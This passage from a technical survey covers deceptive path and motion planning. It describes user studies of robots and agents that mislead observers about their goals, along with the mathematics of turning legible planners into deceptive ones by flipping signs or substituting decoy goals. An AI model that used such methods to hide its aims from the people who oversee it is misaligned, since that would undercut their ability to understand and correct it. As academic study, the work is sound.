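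The percentages need some caution because they describe about 54 drawings by six people, who changed strategy from one layout to the next to try something new. Masters and Sardina cite a larger catalogue from a pencil-and-paper study by Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006), who asked people to draw routes as if under surveillance and found 38 recognisable strategies. The novices' preference for exaggeration also shows only what people think will fool someone else. Several novices relied on timing, making the dot dart to the goal at the end or move slowly to suggest doubt. The 2015 objectives determine the shape of a path but aren't designed to use pauses or changes of speed.

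### Whether viewers believe it

To find out what fools people, Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 viewers on Mechanical Turk and kept the 234 who passed a control question. Each watched one clip of a dot moving towards one of two goals, guessed which one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The dot followed a straight line, a novice's hovering path, the animator's main path or the planner's exaggerated path. The clip stopped near the beginning, in the middle or near the end, by which point every path had started to turn towards the true goal.

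Taken over all three stopping points, each deceptive path produced significantly more wrong answers than the straight line. But they worked at different times:

- Near the beginning, the planner's and the novice's paths fooled viewers about equally well. Some viewers read the animator's path correctly, because the dot seemed to be veering back towards the true goal.
- In the middle, all three worked very well.
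- Near the end, 65% of viewers saw through the planner's path, and it no longer did significantly better than the straight line. Its smooth curve gave the goal away sooner than the animator's sharp turn. The novice's hovering path held up best.

Dragan and colleagues conclude that the planner performs almost as well as the animator, though they call the result of their equivalence test marginal ($p = 0.07$, with a tolerance of 0.1 in the share of wrong answers). The novice did better than both by making the dot linger, a strategy the planner lacks.

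A larger experiment compared exaggeration, switching and ambiguity. Dragan and colleagues recruited 360 people and kept 313. Each saw one clip of one strategy, cut at one of six evenly spaced moments. Exaggeration fooled viewers most, ambiguity came second and switching last, and all the differences were significant. The model had correctly predicted that exaggeration would fool viewers most, but it underestimated how well both exaggeration and ambiguity would work and overestimated switching, perhaps because of where the clips stopped.

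The viewers' comments show that real observers differ from the model. Many who saw the ambiguous path were unsure of the goal, as intended, but a surprising number were very confident that the dot was "clearly" going to one of the goals when it was moving straight up the middle. The planner misled these viewers even though it kept the model's posterior at 0.5. An agent that hides its goal from the observer model may therefore give people firm false beliefs whose content nobody planned.

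With the switching path, some viewers judged by the dot's last movement, much as in the crude rule that Baker and colleagues compared with inverse planning. Others chose the side where the dot had spent more time. The observer model can't reproduce this second strategy, because time already spent on one side doesn't affect its posterior. The second strategy may also help explain why hovering worked so well.

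The scoring somewhat favours exaggeration. Viewers had to name one of two goals, so if a path hides its goal perfectly and everyone guesses, about half the answers will still be correct, while a path that misleads perfectly can make every answer wrong. Dragan and colleagues also weighted the answers by confidence, counting correct ones as negative, and got the same ranking. But a completely undecided viewer still scores near the middle of that scale, even though she is the ideal result for an agent trying to hide its goal. The experiment shows that exaggeration produces the most false beliefs, but not which strategy best keeps an observer undecided.

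### A robot arm, and human ones

Dragan and colleagues then planned an exaggerated, deceptive reach for a robot arm with seven joints and compared it with the arm's predictable reach. Planning either reach took less than a second. Another 120 people on Mechanical Turk each judged one clip, stopped at one of three points. The deceptive reach again produced far more wrong answers, and this time the stopping point made no significant difference.

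The comments suggest that the motion deceives viewers because they assume the robot moves efficiently. One viewer thought the arm's first move to the left "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle." When the arm later turned towards that other bottle, some viewers who had already settled on the decoy supposed that the robot was adjusting its arm or looking for a better angle for its grip. The observer model predicts a quicker correction, since its posterior changes as soon as the hand's position does.

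A few viewers guessed correctly from the start, but their reasoning relied on mistaken ideas about how the arm could move. As with HERB's legible reaches, people's beliefs about a robot's joints affect what they infer from its path. Viewers who misunderstand an unfamiliar robot's body may guess correctly despite a deceptive reach or be misled by an honest one.

Finally, a motion-capture system recorded six people trying to deceive as they reached for objects on a table. Three exaggerated towards the wrong object and changed course just before reaching it, and one of the paths looked much like the robot's. A fourth lined up the hand with the wrong object first, as the animator had done, and a fifth used the torso more than the arm. Dragan and colleagues say that the majority seemed to match the model, though only three of the six clearly exaggerated.

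The sixth person moved normally towards the wrong object and then switched, arguing that in a game, an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspect a trick. The model's naive observer can't suspect one, but a wary observer might find a plain reach towards A more convincing than an exaggerated one.

### The viewers' task

The viewers in these experiments had little reason to be on guard. Each saw one short clip with two possible goals and lost nothing by answering wrong. They never saw where the movement ended, so they couldn't learn that the first half of a reach might be a feint. The results therefore apply to a first encounter with someone who isn't expecting deception. In later experiments by Dragan and colleagues, exaggeration lost its advantage as the rounds went on, and people who played against a deceptive robot trusted it less afterwards.

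The restriction to two goals may also make it look easier than it is to steer a viewer toward a particular wrong goal, because a viewer who rejects the true goal has only the decoy left. On a crowded table, she might settle on a third object instead. That would be enough for an agent that only wants to conceal its goal, but not for one that needs her to reach for a particular wrong bottle.

Experimenters can vary what viewers know without changing the paths. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) describes a user study that did this, using deception about how a group's final destinations are distributed. One set of participants knew from the start that the study was about deception, and another set found out only afterwards. Both sets saw exaggerated and ambiguous behaviour, as well as honest behaviour for the true and decoy distributions. Comparing the two sets can separate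 the effect of a path's shape from the effect of the viewer's trust in it, which was not possible with the 2015 clips.

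## When the two objectives are exact opposites, and when they are not

Most experiments on deceptive motion asked viewers to choose between two goals, which also makes the mathematics unusually simple. When a viewer thinks one goal is less likely, the other must seem more likely, so changing one sign turns a planner that signals its goal into one that misleads. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that researchers commonly think of deceptive planning as an inversion of intention recognition. The inversion is exact under a few conditions, most of which fail when there are more than two goals or when the aim or the score is different.

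### The proof for two goals

Let $P_t(A)$ and $P_t(B)$ be the observer's posteriors for the two bottles at time $t$, with B as the true goal, and let $w(t)$ be any weight on the moments of the movement. The two posteriors always add up to 1, so

$$\int_0^T P_t(B)\,w(t)\,dt \;+\; \int_0^T P_t(A)\,w(t)\,dt \;=\; \int_0^T w(t)\,dt$$

The right-hand side is the same for every path of duration $T$. Changing the path to lower the first integral therefore raises the second by the same amount, so the path that minimises belief in B also maximises belief in A. This holds for any prior and any cost function, because the proof requires only that probabilities sum to 1.

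Dragan and colleagues state this equivalence for their deceptive objectives, and add that with two goals, being legible optimises the negative of the score for exaggeration. Yammanuru and colleagues define an illegibility score by replacing $P$ with $1-P$ in the legibility score, which gives

$$\text{legibility} + \text{illegibility} = 1$$

This equation is true for any number of goals. But only with two goals does $1-P$ stand for belief in one particular wrong goal.

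The two scores also need the same weight $w(t)$. The usual legibility score has the weight $T-t$, while the 2015 deception objectives weight all moments equally. Suppose one path keeps the observer's belief in B at 0.2 for the first half of the movement and 0.8 for the second, and another keeps it at 0.45 throughout. With equal weights the averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first path is more deceptive. With the weight $T-t$, the first half counts for three quarters of the average, so the averages become 0.35 and 0.45 and the second path is more deceptive. Flipping the sign of the usual legibility score therefore gives a slightly different planner from the one Dragan and colleagues tested. Their remark is exact if the legible planner uses a constant weight, which Dragan and Srinivasa allow. Yammanuru and colleagues use $T-t$ on both sides.

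The duration must also be fixed. If the agent could choose how long to take, minimising the unweighted integral for B would favour short trips, while maximising the one for A would favour long ones. Dragan and colleagues avoid this by giving every path the same number of points, equally spaced in time.

### What the same belief costs

The proof covers beliefs but not the movement needed to produce them. In that movement, legible and deceptive motion are not exact opposites even with two goals, because the deceptive agent still has to reach B. The table uses the earlier example of the hand at $(0,0)$, with A at $(-3,4)$ and B at $(3,4)$. The hand takes a first step of one unit and then goes straight to B.

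| First step | Posterior for B after the step | Length of the whole trip | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards B, to (0.6, 0.8) | 0.69 | 5.00 | 0% |
| Its mirror image, to (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.31 | 5.82 | 16% |
| Sideways to (1, 0) | 0.77 | 5.47 | 9% |
| Its mirror image, to (−1, 0) | 0.23 | 6.66 | 33% |
| Straight up to (0, 1) | 0.50 | 5.24 | 5% |

The two sideways steps produce equally strong beliefs, but the true belief adds 9% to the trip and the false one adds 33%.

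The observer's formula gives the size of this gap exactly. After the mirrored step, the hand is as far from B as it would have been from A after the honest one, so the misleading trip is longer by the difference between those two distances. With equal priors and equal starting distances, the observer's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are this same difference. So if $p$ is the probability that the honest step earns for B, and its mirror image earns for A,

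$$\text{cost of misleading trip} - \text{cost of honest trip} \;=\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the sideways step this is 1.19 units. Producing a false belief of 0.9 takes 2.2 more units of travel than producing a true belief of the same strength, and a false belief of 0.99 takes 4.6 more. In this layout the gap can't exceed 6 units, the distance between the bottles, which is the extra distance the agent travels if it goes all the way to A first.

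The gap is divided by the parameter $\beta$, which measures how strictly the observer expects efficiency. A strict observer can therefore be misled with a smaller deviation than a lax one, because she reads more into it. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) considers the extreme case of an observer who expects no efficiency at all. She finds every goal equally likely whatever the agent does, so nothing can mislead her and the deceptive planner takes the shortest path. A legible planner has nothing to gain from a detour either, so both planners produce the same movement.

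The asymmetry also appears when both planners may add the same amount to the trip, say 9%. The legible planner can raise belief in B to 0.77 with its first unit of movement. The deceptive planner can step no farther left than $(-0.28, 0.96)$, where belief in A is only 0.60. If an engineer flips the sign of the objective and keeps the same limit, the new planner deceives less well than the original one signalled.

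With squared speed as the cost, which the real planners use, the difference is larger. The observer's belief then depends only on how far left or right of the middle the hand is at a given moment. A fifth of the way through the straight movement, the hand is 0.6 units to the right. It has to shift by 0.4 to be 1 unit to the right at that moment, but by 1.6 to be 1 unit to the left. The extra cost grows with the square of the shift, so it is 16 times as large for the misleading version, at 64% of the straight path's cost compared with 4%.

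Dragan and colleagues describe a trade-off of this kind in words: with two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy deception takes. The example shows the same pattern. When the bottles are 5 units away and 6 units apart, a direct step towards B gives it 0.69, and the mirror image of that step adds 16% to the trip. When they are only 2 units apart, these figures fall to 0.52 and 2%. On a crowded table, early motion signals and misleads only weakly, but a given detour towards the decoy adds little to the trip.

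An agent whose candidate goals lie in opposite directions is at the other end of this trade-off. Yammanuru and colleagues tested such a layout and found that the straight path was already the most legible one, scoring 0.676. A path planned to mislead scored 0.234. For several steps in the middle of that path, the observer model gave the decoy a probability close to 1, and it did not favor the true goal until nearly the 30th of 40 points. They don't report the path's length, but an agent that sets off in the wrong direction has to travel the extra distance back.

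### Which wrong belief

With three goals, lowering the observer's belief in the true goal no longer determines what she believes instead. If she gives the true goal a probability of 0.2, she may split the rest as 0.4 and 0.4 or as 0.75 and 0.05. The illegibility score is 0.8 in both cases, even though she strongly favors one wrong goal only in the second.

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, describe a cost that separates the two cases. It is

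$$1 + P(G^*) - \max_{G \neq G^*} P(G)$$

where $G^*$ is the true goal, and a misleading agent minimises it. For an agent that hides its goal they use a different cost, the sum of the gaps between the probabilities of every pair of goals. The table applies these measures to four sets of beliefs, counting each pair once.

| Belief in the true goal and two wrong ones | Illegibility | Misleading cost | Hiding cost |
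|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The misleading cost also fails to capture some differences between beliefs. It gives the first and third rows the same value, although the observer considers the true goal twice as likely in the third. No single number can rank all these beliefs, and which belief an agent should want the observer to hold depends on what the observer will do with it.

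If she can guard only one of the three bottles, she picks a wrong one in both of the first two rows. If she can guard two, the first row is better for the agent, because she guards both wrong bottles. In the second row she guards the likeliest wrong bottle and then the true one, since 0.2 is more than 0.05, so the more confident false belief gives the agent a worse result. In Suttle and colleagues' work, the observer can close routes or make them harder to use, and she chooses whichever intervention she expects to hinder the agent most. Their planner picks paths that carry little useful information for that choice.

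With a third goal, the test for whether a step is deceptive becomes ambiguous. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* gives two versions of Masters and Sardina's test. In the text, a step is deceptive if the true goal is no more probable than some other goal, but in the formula, the true goal must be no more probable than every other goal. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two goals. If the beliefs are 0.3 for the true goal and 0.6 and 0.1 for the others, the step is deceptive under the first version and truthful under the second.

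A third goal can also stop the reversed planner from changing its starting path. If three bottles stand in a row and the agent wants the middle one, Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the straight path, which is already the most legible. A small shift to the left lowers belief in the middle bottle exactly as much as an equal shift to the right, so the gradient on the straight path is zero and reversing its sign changes nothing. The planner therefore returns the most legible path as its "deceptive" one. A planner that tries random variations would avoid this problem, and so would one that had been told which neighbouring bottle to suggest.

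Dragan and colleagues also had novices draw paths in layouts with three goals. The novices could have headed in the general direction of the wrong goals without favouring one, but they mostly exaggerated or switched, as they had with two goals.

Even with only two bottles, a real observer may have a third hypothesis, that the agent wants neither. With Sreedharan and colleagues' extra hypothesis included, the earlier 7-unit loop leaves a probability of just 0.18 for B and 0.08 for A. The loop therefore does very well if the planner's only objective is to minimise belief in B, though it has not made A any more plausible. A robot can lower belief in B just by looking broken. A few of the novices' drawings used this idea, and Dragan and colleagues' analysis had a category for unusual strategies such as moving "as if the robot is broken".

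### Hiding lies in the middle

With two goals, the observer's belief in B ranges from 1 (she is sure of the truth) to 0 (she is sure of the decoy). An agent that wants to hide its goal aims for 0.5. The legibility score pushes the belief towards 1 with one sign and towards 0 with the other, so neither sign aims for 0.5. Removing the score doesn't help either, because the agent then takes the straight path, on which the belief in B averages 0.85.

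Hiding the true goal needs its own term in the objective. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* penalizes the difference between the distances to the true and false goals, which keeps the ambiguous agent near the middle line. A second term rewards progress towards the true goal. A schedule determines when the agent leaves the middle line by changing the balance between the two terms, either suddenly or by gradually raising or lowering the weight on ambiguity.

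The hiding cost that Suttle and colleagues use shows how different this aim is. It compares every goal with every other and does not single out the true one, so it stays the same whichever goal the agent is heading for. The true goal affects the plan only through the requirement to arrive there. Reversing the sign of this cost produces decisive movement that makes some goal stand out, which is honest if that goal is the true one and misleading otherwise. In the two-bottle layout, a planner that improves a path step by step would probably end up honest, because it starts from the straight path, which already favours B.

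Yammanuru and colleagues' verbal definition of illegibility includes both delaying a correct guess and causing a quick, confident wrong one. Their formula $1-P$ doesn't distinguish between them, but they then define separate scores for the decoy and ambiguous strategies.

Their treatment of an observer who sees nothing also undermines the symmetry. They give every goal, including the true one, a probability of 0 in that case, so the probabilities no longer sum to 1. A path that stays out of sight therefore gets a legibility of 0 and an illegibility of 1, which is better than any visible decoy path could achieve. An observer who has seen nothing should instead keep her prior, which would be 0.25 for the true goal if there were four equally likely goals. In one of their tests, a decoy path that stayed in view had a legibility of 0.266 and an avoiding path had 0. Much of the apparent advantage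 of avoidance comes from this convention, although an agent may still have good reasons to stay out of an enemy's sight.

### The choice of score

So far, the legibility score has used the probability $P$ itself, which lies between 0 and 1. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, compare the observer's beliefs with the truth by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. When the truth is a single goal, this scores a plan by $\ln P$, the logarithm of the probability of the true goal. A third option is the log odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. With two goals, it closely resembles the log ratio that Liu and colleagues use in their shared-autonomy robot.

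All three rise and fall together at any one moment, but they behave very differently when beliefs are strong. The last two columns show how strongly the planner pushes on a point of the path, as a multiple of the gradient $\nabla(V_A - V_B)$.

| Belief in the true goal, $P$ | $\ln P$ | Log odds | Push when scoring $P$ | Push when scoring $\ln P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
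| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | −9.21 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

A planner that scores $P$ has little incentive to keep persuading the observer once she has made up her mind, whether she is right or wrong. With $\ln P$, the legible planner's incentive also fades as belief in the true goal approaches 1, because the score can't rise above 0. The deceptive planner, which minimizes $\ln P$, has no such limit. Its incentive to convince the observer further is stronger when she is already 99% sure of the wrong goal than when she was undecided. With the log odds, the incentive stays constant for both planners, however certain the observer becomes.

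How far the reversed planner can go depends on the observer model. If the cost is path length, the distance between the bottles limits the log odds, and in the example $\ln P$ can't fall below about −6. With squared speed there is no limit, since the hand can always swing farther out past A. Persiani and Hellström's observer also has a built-in limit. For each goal, she divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions she has seen. This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and she weights each goal by the exponential of the ratio over a fixed temperature. One goal can therefore be only a limited number of times likelier than another, however strange the plan. Reversing the objective would still reward confident error, but only up to a fixed amount.

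Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, build the logarithm into an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent chooses actions by their value $Q$, an estimate of the reward each will eventually bring, and legibility changes this value to

$$Q_{\text{leg}} = Q + \alpha \ln P(\pi \mid a, s)$$

Here $P(\pi \mid a, s)$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's actual policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) when she sees the agent take action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) uses the same kind of cross-entropy score and defines a legible policy as one that an observer can tell apart from a set of others.

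In the experiment, agents walked through tunnels, and each preferred cells of one colour. As $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 5, measured legibility rose from 0.30 to 0.51, the share of reward from other colours fell from 0.29 to 0.11, and the tunnel completion rate fell from 99% to 87%. Persiani and Hellström tested only positive values of $\alpha$, for which the added term is a penalty or zero. A negative $\alpha$ would turn the penalty into a bonus that grows without limit as the observer's belief in the true policy approaches 0, and this bonus could outweigh any fixed reward for the task.

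The minus sign must apply only to the belief term. Persiani and Hellström use existing planners to generate up to 200 plans for the true goal, then choose the one with the highest legibility minus $\gamma$ times its length. Reversing this whole expression would reward the agent for long plans as well as for false beliefs. The length penalty matters even for the honest agent. Without it, the most legible plans were on average 2.09 times as long as the optimal ones across nine standard planning problems, and over 6 times as long in one about stacking blocks, because loops of repeated actions kept raising the score. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the extra length disappeared, but so did nearly all the gain in legibility. A deceptive agent would need such a penalty at least as much.

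### Putting a decoy in the true goal's place

There is another way to turn a legible planner into a misleading one, and it leaves every sign as it was. A legible planner uses the goal twice, first as the place where the path must end and then as the goal whose posterior the score rewards. In an honest planner these are the same. If the designer keeps the true goal $G^*$ as the end of the path and puts a decoy $G_D$ into the score, the planner solves

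$$\max \frac{\int_0^T P_t(G_D)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt} \qquad \text{with the path ending at } G^*$$

This is Yammanuru and colleagues' decoy score, which is the same as the 2015 exaggeration objective except for the time weights. The planner still maximises legibility, but it is given the wrong goal to communicate.

The proof at the start of this section shows that goal substitution and a change of sign are the same operation when there are two goals and the score uses $P$ itself. This also holds for the log odds, because swapping A and B turns $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ into its negative, but it does not hold for the logarithm alone. Suppose one path keeps the belief in B at 0.01 for half the time and at 0.6 for the other half, and another keeps it at 0.2 throughout. A planner that minimises the average of $\ln P(B)$ chooses the first path, which scores −2.56 against −1.61, because the half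 with near-certain error outweighs the half in which the observer leans towards the truth. A planner that maximises the average of $\ln P(A)$ chooses the second path, which scores −0.22 against −0.46. For most purposes the second path is clearly the better deception, so with a logarithmic score, substituting the goal produces more sensible deception than flipping the sign.

With three or more goals, substitution also specifies which wrong goal should gain belief, which a change of sign does not. It frees the planner that was stuck on the way to the middle bottle, because a shift to the right makes the right-hand bottle more likely. But it doesn't ensure that the true goal loses belief. Beliefs of 0.6 in the decoy and 0.4 in the true goal get a better decoy score than 0.5 and 0.1, although the observer is four times as likely to suspect the truth. Belief can also stay with the other goals.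 On one path that Yammanuru and colleagues planned towards a decoy, belief averaged 0.266 in the true goal and 0.313 in the decoy. The other goals kept the remaining 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 they had on the straight path.

The designer must then choose a decoy, which an honest planner never has to do. Dragan and colleagues say this choice gives the deceiver more flexibility, but they left open how to find the best decoy quickly. Suppose a third bottle stands halfway between A and B, and B is still the true goal. The table shows what happens when the hand first moves one unit straight towards each possible decoy, if the observer starts out believing the three bottles are equally likely goals.

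| Decoy | Belief in the decoy | Belief in B | Extra length of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle bottle | 0.39 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Bottle A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 16% |

Using the middle bottle as the decoy adds less distance, but it lies nearly on the way to B, and the first step hardly lowers the observer's belief in B. Using bottle A adds three times as much distance and hides the true goal better. Even then, the observer assigns the middle bottle a probability of 0.35, so one step is not enough if the agent needs her to reach for A in particular.

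## Planners that inform or mislead by a change of setting

An engineer has to alter the legible planners described so far to make them deceive, either by flipping a sign or by replacing the true goal with a decoy. Several other planners take the choice to inform or deceive as an input, so the same program can inform one observer and deceive another. Some of these can only leave an observer undecided about the goal, while others can convince her of a wrong one.

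### Counting the goals that remain possible

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) covers planning for tasks made up of separate actions, such as loading cargo or stacking blocks. The observer receives a signal after each action instead of seeing the action itself, and several actions can give the same signal. She starts with every situation that fits what she knows. After each signal, she works out which situations the agent could now be in, based on where it might have been before and which actions produce that signal. A goal is still possible at the end of the plan if at least one of the remaining situations satisfies it.

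A $k$-ambiguous plan reaches the true goal and leaves at least $k$ candidate goals possible, while a $j$-legible plan reaches it and leaves at most $j$ possible. With five candidate goals, a plan with $k=5$ rules out none of them, and a plan with $j=1$ reveals the true one. The remaining goals are counted only at the end of the plan, so a plan that reveals its goal at the last step still counts as legible, whereas legible motion is meant to reveal the goal quickly.

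This observer considers a wasteful plan just as possible as a direct one, and learns only from what the signals rule out. In Kulkarni and colleagues' main example, a port has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. The observer knows the port's stock at the start. Her informants tell her when the port loads a crate and when new cargo arrives, but they can't identify the crates. She can work out which crate went onto the ship from what she knows about the stock if the port loads it before taking in the new cargo, but not if the new cargo comes first.

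The two plans contain the same actions in a different order, so the port can choose either one without making its plan longer. With the two bottles, even keeping the observer undecided made the trip longer, because the hand had to leave the straight path to B.

The 2018 version of *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* includes a demonstration in which a real robot has to put sugar in a cup while a person watches, unsure whether it is adding sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracts her by asking her to stir, then pours from an unlabelled container that holds sugar. She learns only that it picked up and poured something. To reveal the ingredient, it gets her attention by asking her to pass the sugar, then pours from the labelled container. Each plan takes three actions. The researchers had written both sets of actions in advance, including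 the effect of the distraction, so the setting only determined which set the robot used.

The same search algorithm finds both kinds of plan, with changes only to the test that decides whether a plan is acceptable and the estimate that guides the search. For a hiding plan, the estimate favours steps that bring other goals closer in the observer's set of situations, while for a legible plan it favours steps that put those goals out of reach.

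Kulkarni and colleagues tested the algorithm on 150 random problems from three standard planning domains. The hiding plans had to leave three goals possible, and the legible plans had to rule out at least one of three. The table shows the average number of actions, excluding 25 problems on which the search ran out of time.

| Domain | Shortest plan | Hiding plan | Legible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
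| Stacking blocks | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Delivery by truck and plane | 23.7 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Delivery by trucks with drivers | 11.2 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

Plans that hide the goal and plans that reveal it take about the same number of actions here. The search doesn't look for the shortest plan of either kind, so some of the extra actions may come from the search itself. Others are there to make the sensor signals misleading. In a block-stacking example from the 2018 version, the hiding plan reaches the true goal after six actions, then spends six more moving other blocks so that the signals also fit two decoy goals.

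An observer with a copy of the planner could run it for each candidate goal and check which run produces the signals she received. To prevent this, Kulkarni and colleagues pick one of the $k$ goals at random, plan as if it were the true one, and record the signals. They then search for a plan that produces the same signals but reaches the true goal. Even an observer with unlimited computing power can then identify the true goal with probability at most $1/k$. This guarantee assumes she considered the goals equally likely beforehand. If she was 80% sure of the true goal at the start, she will remain at least 80% sure, however large $k$ is.

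The settings $j$ and $k$ range from informing the observer to hiding the goal from her, but neither can give her a false belief. Her signals are accurate, so she never rules out the actual situation or the true goal, and if only one goal remains possible, it is the true one.

### A friend and an enemy at once

A footballer's feint can confuse an opponent and signal to a teammate at the same time. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) look for plans that do both by applying the limit $k$ to an enemy and the limit $j$ to a friend.

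In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages from the two at factory A and the two at factory B, which makes six possible pairs. The friend can use a barcode database to find out which factory each package came from, but not which package it is. The enemy can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend and six for the enemy. If it takes both packages from A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, but all six remain possible for the enemy.

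Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by

$$\frac{\text{goals possible for the enemy} \;-\; \text{goals possible for the friend}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidate goals. The first plan scores $(6-4)/5 = 0.4$ and the second scores $(6-1)/5 = 1$, the maximum. The example favours the planner because the truck may choose which packages to deliver. If it had to deliver one from each factory, it could never score more than 0.4.

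If the friend and the enemy had the same sensors and the same prior knowledge, every plan would leave them with the same possible goals and score 0. Kulkarni and colleagues say in a footnote that there would then be nothing to balance. The planner exploits a difference in what the two observers can see, so it has to know both sets of sensors.

The first of two methods, an integer program, translates the whole problem into equations over yes-or-no variables and finds the best plan of a given length. It scored highest on three small problem types but couldn't handle the three larger ones. The second, a guided search, accepts any plan within preset limits for $k$ and $j$, and it handled all six. On the larger types, it averaged 0.26 for stacking blocks and 0.24 and 0.36 for the two delivery domains, better than planners that only hid or only informed.

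With five candidate goals, a score of 0.25 means that the enemy is left with one more possible goal than the friend. On average, the gap was 1 to 1.5 goals, although the friend had much better sensors, which could partly tell her which objects each action involved, while the enemy knew only the type of action.

### Rewards that depend on the observer's belief

A planner can mislead only an observer whose beliefs can be wrong. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), Miura and Zilberstein proposed a general definition of observer-aware planning. It builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world. Such a process has states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action.

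An observer-aware Markov decision process adds a set of types, such as the agent's possible goals, and a function $B$ that turns the history so far, $h_t$, into the observer's belief about the type. The reward $R$ can then depend on this belief as well as on the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, R\big(s_t, a_t, B(h_t)\big)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually below 1 and makes early rewards count more, much as the weight $T-t$ does in the legibility score. For $B$, Miura and Zilberstein mostly use Baker and colleagues' model of how people infer goals.

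The designer makes an agent inform or mislead by choosing $R$. For a legible agent, $R$ can be minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. For a misleading agent, the designer replaces the true goal in that distance with a decoy. For a hiding agent, Miura and Zilberstein suggest rewarding entropy. When there are two goals, a target belief of 0.5 in each ranks beliefs in the same order as entropy does. The table applies these three targets to the hand's first step in the two-bottle example, where B is the true goal.

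| First step | Belief in B | Reward for informing | Reward for hiding | Reward for misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards B | 0.69 | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.98 |
| Straight up | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Mirror image of the step towards B | 0.31 | −0.98 | −0.27 | −0.43 |

An agent with only the hiding reward could stand still forever, so the reward must also include progress with the task.

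The same definition works for tasks with discrete steps. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either "ARMS" or "RAMS", and its true goal is "ARMS". The most efficient first move is to unstack the S, but that move fits both words. The legible agent instead starts by putting the R on top of the A. "RAMS" then takes more moves to spell than "ARMS", so the observer can tell which word the agent wants.

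In its most general form, this kind of planning needs nested beliefs. The agent has beliefs about the observer's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the agent, and so on. A model called the interactive partially observable Markov decision process represents all of this. Miura and Zilberstein show that it reduces to their simpler model under five assumptions:

- The observer watches but doesn't act.
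- The agent knows what she can observe and how she interprets it.
- She sees every state and every action.
- The agent sees every state.
- The reward depends on the observer only through her belief.

The agent can then calculate her belief from the history. The first two assumptions suit a cooperative user better than an enemy, who may intervene and has no reason to reveal how she draws conclusions. Miura and Zilberstein warn that $B$ needs particular care when the agent is deceptive, because most models of goal inference assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching.

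Planning remains hard even with these assumptions. If the observer is Bayesian, deciding whether any plan reaches a given value within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Solving such problems requires memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but every known method can take exponential time. Planning with nested models is harder still, and for Kulkarni and colleagues' problem the memory required can also grow exponentially.

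The limit on memory holds for any reward that is easy enough to calculate, whether honest or deceptive. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem can be this hard by constructing a reward that encodes a logic puzzle, so their result doesn't establish whether informing or misleading is harder. In their tests, exact search could not solve some problems within an hour and 2 GB of memory, but a method based on random simulations usually found good plans. The tests covered legible behaviour and related ways of informing an observer, but not deception.

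*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. She receives partial observations, as in the port example, but turns them into probabilities. The agent still knows everything, including what she has seen. The quantity she is inferring may also change along the way, for example if the agent switches goals. These changes leave the problem in the same complexity class.

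In one of their mazes, there are three possible goals and the observer can see only one row of cells. An agent heading for the left goal walks to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before going on, to make her more certain of its goal. When it steps out of sight there, her belief in the left goal rises again, because she might have seen it in the next cell if it were heading for another goal. In another maze, she notices the agent in a visible cell only half the time, so it takes a longer route with more visible cells. These agents try to inform her, but an agent that wanted to hide could also use the fact that an observer learns something from not seeing it.

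### A motive for each observer

Yammanuru and colleagues return to continuous paths like the hand's. Their planner, DUBIOUS, gives each observer $o$ a region she can see and a motive $M_o$ between −1 for an opponent and 1 for a friend. The planner knows the regions and motives in advance, and they don't change. If $L_o$ is the legibility score of the part of the path she can see, and $I_o$ its illegibility score, the problem is to maximise

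$$\sum_{M_o \ge 0} M_o\,L_o \;+\; \sum_{M_o < 0} |M_o|\,I_o$$

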